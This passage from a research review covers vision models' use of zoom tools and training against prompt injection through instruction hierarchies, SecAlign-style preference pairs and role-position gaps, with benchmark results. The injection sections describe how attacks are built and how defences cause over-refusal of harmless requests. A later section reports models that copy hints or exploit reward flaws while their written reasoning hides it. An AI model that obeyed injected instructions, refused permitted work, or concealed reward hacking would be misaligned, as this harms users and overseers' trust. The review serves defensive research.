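Ma and colleagues then looked at individual questions, where a tool can correct a wrong answer or turn a right answer wrong. Training mainly reduced the second effect, making the models less likely to lose a correct answer after a call. Qwen2.5-VL also became less distracted by the tool's instructions in its prompt. Calls became more successful on questions the model had failed before training, but not on those it still couldn't answer without the tool.

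After training, Qwen2.5-VL still failed 370 such questions on three benchmarks with the tool available. It didn't call the tool in 271 of them. Two of the researchers examined 100 of these and judged that the model should have called it in 82. In the other 99 failures, the model did call the tool. The crop was wrong in 52, right but too unclear to help in 10, and right and clear enough to use in 37. The model sometimes failed to use good evidence, but more often failed to get any.

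### Rewarding useful crops

One remedy is to reward each tool call for returning something relevant. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that crops pictures by writing short programs. Its reward is

$$R=\lambda_{\text{acc}}\,r_{\text{acc}}+\lambda_{\text{tool}}\,r_{\text{tool}}$$

where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is the score for the answer, $r_{\text{tool}}$ is the average score of the tool steps, and the weight on tools is the smaller of the two. A 32-billion-parameter judge scores each step from the question and the returned image alone. It never sees the model's reasoning or code, so the model can't earn credit by describing a useless crop well. On questions that don't need a visual search, the tool score stays near zero except for penalties for clear misuse, since a bonus there would encourage pointless calls.

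When trained with a reward for accuracy alone, the model averaged 67.5% on perception benchmarks and 51.2% on reasoning benchmarks. The same starting model trained with the full reward averaged 69.7% and 54.2%. The accuracy-only version also drifted towards reasoning in text without tools.

On V\*, CodeV gave a correct answer and made at least one crop containing the target on 68.0% of questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes and 34.1% for Pixel Reasoner. CodeV's share was only 13.3% on HR-Bench 8K, a test with larger, very high-resolution images. This measure is close to what training rewarded, and it shows where the model looked but not whether it used what it found.

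Hou and colleagues therefore also replaced the returned crops with random ones. CodeV changed its next tool action in 44.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% for DeepEyes, but changed its final answer in only 8.9%, compared with 5.2%. CodeV often responded to a random crop by taking a different route, usually to the same answer.

### Does the model recognise what is in the crop?

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested the step between receiving a crop and answering. They replaced each model's first crop with one that was either centred on the target or missed it, then checked whether the model wrote in its next piece of reasoning that the target was there. The last row is their own model, FaithTwI.

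| | Claimed to see an absent target | Denied seeing a visible target | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% | 50.0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI | 2.2% | 8.7% | 94.5% |

DeepEyes almost always answered that the target was present and CodeV that it was absent, so a test with only one kind of crop would have made one of them look nearly perfect. CodeV's result also shows that rewarding the crop itself can teach a model to point the tool at the right place without teaching it to read the result.

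Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training to see how this develops. The model's accuracy on V\* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the rate at which it reported absent targets as present rose from 51.7% to 100%. They suggest that as the model gets better at answering directly, fewer training questions require zooming, so less of the reward depends on reading the crop correctly.

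### Choosing questions that need zooming

Their remedy is to keep choosing questions for which a good crop would help the current model. For each question, they compare the model's accuracy from the whole picture with its accuracy when it also receives the correct crop, $V^+$, and keep the question if

$$\text{acc}(I,V^+,q)-\text{acc}(I,q)\ge\delta$$

where $q$ is the question and $\delta$ is a fixed minimum gain. If a model is right 3 times in 10 without the crop and 8 times with it, the gain is 0.5. Once training has taught it to answer correctly 8 times in 10 from the whole picture, the gain has mostly gone and the question drops out. This resembles Ye and colleagues' test of visual necessity, but it follows the model as it changes. The crop serves only to choose questions, and the model has to find the region for itself during training.

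The researchers used software to locate small objects and write 13,000 questions about them. In 7.5% of the questions, they hid the evidence, so the right response was to say the question was unanswerable. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on 1,000 worked examples, some of which showed it recovering from a crop that missed the target. The researchers also added a bonus for answering correctly without the tool on questions the model could already answer reliably that way.

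| | Rollouts with a call, end of training | HR-Bench 8K | Right about the crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.8% | 77.3% | 94.5% |
| Without the direct-answer bonus | 99.4% | 74.8% | 92.6% |
| Without selection or the bonus | 98.3% | 71.9% | 91.9% |
| Without selection | Under 1% | 71.5% | Not reported |
| Without the worked examples | Not reported | 73.3% | 51.9% |

Selection and the bonus together added 5.4 points on HR-Bench 8K. The bonus alone was harmful because it pushed tool use below 1% by step 24.

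The two parts helped much less with recognising what the crop showed, which the model already did with 91.9% accuracy without them. The worked examples mattered far more, because without them the model reported absent targets as present 96.3% of the time. Most of the improvement in faithfulness seems to come from showing the model how to respond to a bad crop before reinforcement learning begins, although the method's title credits data selection.

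The finished model did benefit from its tool. It scored 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K with the tool and 71.5% without it. A version trained and tested without tools scored 70.6%. The same researchers measured a gain of only 1.1 points from tool access for CodeV on that benchmark.

### Does running code give different results?

Running a program could in principle be different, because a program can do calculations that a model can't do reliably by itself, which would make the direct route weaker. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a zoom tool and the ability to run Python code. They prepared three starting models, using worked examples with one call for the first, two or three for the second, and at least four for the third. All three then had the same GRPO training, which rewarded only correct answers.

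| Calls in each tool-use example | Test questions with a call, after training | Accuracy with tools | Accuracy without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| Two or three | 20.8% | 67.7% | 70.6% |
| Four or more | 5.4% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

The overall pattern is similar to the one for zooming. Accuracy was similar despite very different amounts of tool use, and access to tools didn't raise it for any of the three. But these figures combine zooming and code across five benchmarks, so we can't tell from them whether models ignore a program's output as often as they ignore a crop. A direct test would replace the program's result with another plausible number and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

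Hu and colleagues derive a rule for when calling becomes more common. Let $I$ be the share of rollouts that include a call, $C$ the accuracy of those rollouts, and $D$ the accuracy of the rest. In an idealised version of reward training on one question,

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=I(1-I)(C-D)$$

Tool calls become more common during training if rollouts with calls are correct more often than rollouts without them, and less common if the reverse is true. For example, if half of rollouts include calls, and accuracy is 60% with calls and 70% without, calling declines, with a rate of change of −0.025. The starting model trained on examples with four or more calls scored 43.5% with tools and 63.5% without, which helps explain why it soon stopped calling tools.

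The rule does not refer to the tool's output. If careful rollouts tend both to include a call and to reach the right answer, calls will become more common even when the output is useless. This could explain why TextCall's empty calls persisted.

The examples with more calls also contained less reasoning before each call, averaging 161 tokens, compared with 623 in the single-call examples. When Hu and colleagues kept only the many-call examples with the longest reasoning, about a quarter of the material, accuracy after reinforcement learning improved on all five benchmarks. The filtered examples also worked better than a random selection of the same size. Training on them didn't consistently make the model call tools more often, so more frequent calling doesn't explain the improvement.

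### Is the reward to blame?

Wang and colleagues suggest that outcome-only reward causes the failures in their audit, because a right answer gets the same reward whether or not the model used the crop. They have not tested this hypothesis, and they say that doing so would require matched training runs that differ only in the reward.

CodeV's comparison of rewards comes closest to answering this question. The model rewarded only for accuracy used tools less as training went on, but that doesn't show whether it ignored what they returned when it did call them. CodeV doesn't report how well this model used its image crops.

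Other results suggest that the reward alone isn't enough to cause the problem. In PRIOR, the same reward led to three very different levels of tool use, depending on the starting examples. In the data-selection experiments, the model trained without selection or the direct-answer bonus was rewarded only for correct answers and format, yet it was right about what its crops showed 91.9% of the time. It trained for only 40 steps, though, and might have ignored its crops more often after a longer run.

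## Does a model learn whose text to follow, or a cue that stands in for it?

A tool can return instructions as well as evidence, so a model also has to decide whose text to act on. Models trained to do this often learn to rely on a cue that usually matches the source of the text, such as the text's position in the prompt. Most of the evidence for this comes from open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, but one of these cues also misled a 70-billion-parameter model.

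Here the channels are all text: the developer's instruction (the *system message*), the user's message, and content from documents and tools. The model receives them as one sequence of tokens. Special tokens called *role labels* mark where each message begins and who sent it, and the designers want the model to rely on these labels.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes an order of priority in which the system message outranks the user's message, which outranks tool output. A model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction that fits the higher-ranking ones. For example, if a developer sets up a car-sales chatbot, it should agree to a user's request to reply in Spanish but not to a request to become a gardening assistant.

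The training data therefore needed examples of both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible ones, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, put the pieces in messages of different rank, and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting ones, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranking instruction.

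This training made GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 63% more robust to conflicting instructions, and up to 34% more robust to kinds of conflict left out of the training data. But it also refused more of the harmless requests in two sets written to resemble forbidden ones, which suggests that it was partly reacting to how a request looked.

### The same words from a different sender

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) tested whether this kind of training teaches a model to use the role labels. Wang, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy, then gave it system messages that restricted what a chatbot could discuss and user requests that broke the restriction. They also added a sentence lifting the restriction. Users don't have the developer's authority to do that, so whether the model follows the sentence should depend on who sent it.

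The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the developer. The original model refused 100% of the time when it came from the user and 74% when it came from the developer. A system message that sets a restriction and then cancels it is odd, so some refusals are understandable, but the training made the model less sensitive to the sender.

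In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues kept attacks out of the training data so that a model couldn't succeed by memorising what attacks look like. They used about 2,300 examples in which the user's message could be read as either material to work on or a request. For example, the system message asks the model to classify questions by the kind of answer they call for, and the user writes, "What if humans could live forever?" The model should respond "Hypothetical" rather than answer the question.

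The table shows how often Llama-3-8B followed the system message on prompts from two online games in which players try to make a model break its instructions. The last two columns each show the results of adding one remedy to the first training set.

| Test set | Before training | First training set | With a position gap | With swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
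| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 4% | 33% | 62% | 96% |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 4% | 33% | 37% | 72% |

The first training set helped a lot, but some of the remaining errors had a pattern. The model tended to obey users who asked for a task, such as a grammar check, that resembled those in the system messages it was trained on. To test whether it was relying on the type of task, the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. A model that used the role labels should have changed its output, but the outputs stayed mostly the same. The model was using the type of task to decide which text to obey.

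Adding swapped examples to the training set removed much of this problem but exposed another. Inserting harmless sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the developer's main instruction made the model much more likely to follow the user. Inserting them after the main instruction had less effect. In a simplified test with yes-or-no answers, accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% after the first few insertions.

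The meaning of those sentences might have confused the model, so the researchers repeated the test, first using blank tokens and then changing only the numbers that mark each token's position. In both cases, the model followed the main instruction less the farther it was from the start, because it had learned to give authority to whatever came first.

### Making the role easier to detect

Wang and colleagues suggest that models pick up such cues because the role labels are a weak signal. A label occupies a few tokens at the start of a message, and pretraining contains little text in that format. Consistent with this, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that writing style can outweigh the role label in a model's internal representation of who wrote a text. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) similarly describes models that often ignore the priority of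 system messages but readily obey social cues such as authority or consensus. In Zeng's analysis, the models detected conflicts between system and user more strongly than social ones, but resolved only the social ones consistently.

Swapped examples make the type of task less predictive. Wang and colleagues' other remedy makes the role more available, by changing the position numbers. If the last token of the system message has position $k$, the first token of the user's message gets

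$$k+1+d$$

where $d$ is a fixed gap, and counting continues normally from there. With a gap of 512, a system message that ends at position 8 is followed by a user message that starts at 521. The order of tokens within each message doesn't change.

The gap improved Llama's results on three of the four test sets in the table. Gemma-2-9B, which already scored at least 99% on the Gandalf sets, improved from 70% to 92% and from 37% to 50% on the other two. The gap also helped models trained with swapped examples to handle inserted sentences. Training the tokens that separate messages had much less effect. The gap is still a position cue, but the software sets it from the role, so the writer of a message can't alter it.

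*ASIDE* (2025) marks every token with its role. For each token that arrives as data, it rotates the embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token). It then fine-tunes the model to use the difference.

### Preferring the answer to the right instruction

Preference training can address the same problem. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, build their preference pairs automatically from an ordinary instruction dataset:

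1. Take an example that has an instruction and some text to work on.
2. Pick a second example at random and add its instruction to the end of the first example's text.
3. Use the answer to the first instruction as the preferred answer and the answer to the added one as the rejected answer.
4. Train the model on these pairs with DPO.

Suppose the developer asks for a summary of a recipe, and the added instruction asks for the capital of Peru. The preferred answer summarises the recipe and the rejected one is "Lima". No person needs to judge the pair, because the way it was built determines which answer is better.

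An earlier method, StruQ, trained models only to produce the preferred answer. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this lowered the average log-probability of the rejected answers to −140, while SecAlign lowered it to −300. The strongest attacks tested on Llama3-8B-Instruct succeeded 97% of the time without special training, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign.

In SecAlign's data, the instruction the model should ignore is always inside the supplied text and always the last instruction in the prompt. "Ignore instructions in supplied text" and "ignore the last instruction" therefore fit every pair equally well.

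### Learning to ignore the last instruction

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that models had learned the second rule. In many agents, the user's request comes after general instructions in the system message. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the added instruction always at the end sometimes ignored such requests and returned an empty reply.

The remedy was to put the added instruction at the start of the supplied text in 45% of examples. The next table shows results on AgentDojo, which tests agents that use tools to carry out tasks. The second column shows which model wrote the preferred and rejected answers.

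| Place of the added instruction in training | Answers written by | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| End only | The model itself | 15.5% | 0% |
| Start or end | The model itself | 84.5% | 1.9% |
| Start or end | An older OpenAI model | 15.5% | 0% |
| Start or end | GPT-5 | 57.7% | 7.7% |

Changing the position raised task completion by 69 points when the model was trained on its own answers. With the same change, the version trained on an older model's answers still completed only 15.5% of tasks. The researchers think that another model's answers also teach its style, which pulls training away from the choice between instructions.

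The two success rates of 0% look better than they are, because an agent that returns nothing can't carry out an attack. The 84.5% also overstates the general benefit. It exceeds the untrained model's score partly because training stopped this Llama model from getting stuck in loops, and other models didn't improve in this way.

Even when its position varies, the trusted instruction always comes before the supplied text, so a model could still fit the training data with the simple rule of following the first instruction and ignoring all later ones. The AgentDojo result is evidence against the model having learned this rule, because a model that followed it would ignore user requests that come after a system message full of instructions.

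Training could also, as a side effect, teach the model to discard anything that looks like an instruction, even when the task is to work on that text. But when asked to rewrite commands without carrying them out, the trained model succeeded 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8% before training. Attacks tailored to the trained model still succeeded 47.1% of the time in one test.

### Harmless text that looks suspicious

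Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested models trained with StruQ and SecAlign on harmless prompts only. They put two exam questions in each prompt and counted refusals. Before either kind of training, Llama-3 refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. These rates rose to 6% and 90% after StruQ training, and to 3.5% and 34% after SecAlign training. Refusing the second question is an error only if that question belongs to the trusted part of the prompt, since both methods are meant to make models ignore requests in supplied text.

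Wording had a similar effect. Inserting one word that is common in attacks into a harmless prompt raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%.

In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent such shortcuts during reinforcement learning. Their tasks are simple, such as including a certain word or keeping a code private, so that failures come from the conflicting instructions and not from the difficulty of the task. During training, a second model writes the conflicting messages and adapts them to the trained model's current weaknesses. A program then checks whether each reply obeys the higher-ranking instruction.

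A model could earn much of this reward by refusing whenever a password comes up. The researchers therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden, and gave no reward for refusing them. GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also trained a version without the harmless requests.

| Training tasks | Robustness to conflicts | Harmless requests handled properly | Helpfulness on safety tests |
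|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Without harmless lookalikes | 95.7% | 83.1% | 61.3% |

If robustness had been the only measure, the version that refused too much would have looked slightly better. The full training had a drawback too. Graders preferred GPT-5-Mini to an older OpenAI model in 66% of ordinary chats, down from 71%.

People who could revise their attacks succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% after. This is a practical improvement whatever cue the model uses. But the conflicting instructions appear only in lower-ranking messages, so these scores can't show whether the model follows the role labels or how such messages usually look.

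### Pairs in which the roles decide the answer

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, come closer to forcing a model to use the role. They write two text-processing instructions, each telling the model to process the message that contains the other. The system message might ask the model to put the user's message inside tags, while the user asks it to swap the capital and small letters in the system message. If $T_i$ is the operation in system message $s_i$ and $T_j$ is the operation in user message $u_j$, the preferred and rejected answers are

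$$y^+=T_i(u_j),\qquad y^-=T_j(s_i)$$

The data also include pairs with the operations swapped, so that the other operation is correct. Preferring certain tasks therefore helps on one pair and hurts on the other, as in Deng and colleagues' training with edited pictures.

DPO on 9,544 such pairs improved both models tested. Performance with a conflict, as a percentage of performance on the same task without one, rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B on benchmarks with quite different tasks. Average performance without conflicts changed by less than two points.

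At least two stand-in cues remain in this data. The system message still comes first, and its instruction mentions "the user message", while the user's mentions "the system message". The benchmark tasks aren't built around such phrases, so the improvement there suggests the models learned more than the wording. Order is harder to rule out, because higher-ranking messages usually come first in real conversations too.

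### Solving the problem or following a hint

A similar choice arises when a prompt contains both a problem and a hint about its answer. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems, rewarding only correct answers. Each problem came with a professor's supposed guess, which was right 75% of the time. As with the invented chart questions, following the guess earns more reward than solving the problem until the model's own accuracy exceeds 75%.

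In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on math problems with hints learned to copy the hints. It failed when the researchers removed the hint or replaced it with a wrong one, and its written reasoning often hid the copying.

The best-known study of such concealment is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which used six kinds of hint. According to a summary in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the models disclosed using a hint in fewer than 20% of cases. Outcome-based reinforcement learning made disclosure more common at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Models that learned to exploit flaws in the reward also didn't mention it, even though nothing in training had penalised them for mentioning it.

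Some experiments of this kind reward only one channel when a hint is present. In a setup adapted from that study, *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) adds a wrong hint to half of the questions and rewards the model for following it, so solving those problems earns nothing. This design can test whether a model admits to using a hint, but not which of two equally rewarded channels it would choose.

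Later work found that models differ widely in how often they acknowledge hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a spread of 50 percentage points among open reasoning models. Jia and colleagues looked only at cases in which a hint had changed the answer, and found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of them and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%.

They also changed how reinforcement learning updates the model. One version keeps the same reward but prevents the update from strengthening the direct connections from the prompt to the final answer, so more of the learning has to pass through the written reasoning. Their methods made the use of hints more visible. In some settings they also made models less likely to follow wrong hints, which is a separate result because a model can openly copy a wrong hint.

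A one-word label can change how often a model adopts a suggested answer. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.5 adopted the suggested answer 95.6% of the time when it was labeled "Instruction:", 72.4% with no label and 11.4% when it was labeled "Example:". The model adopted suggested answers much less often on math word problems, where it had to work out the answer.
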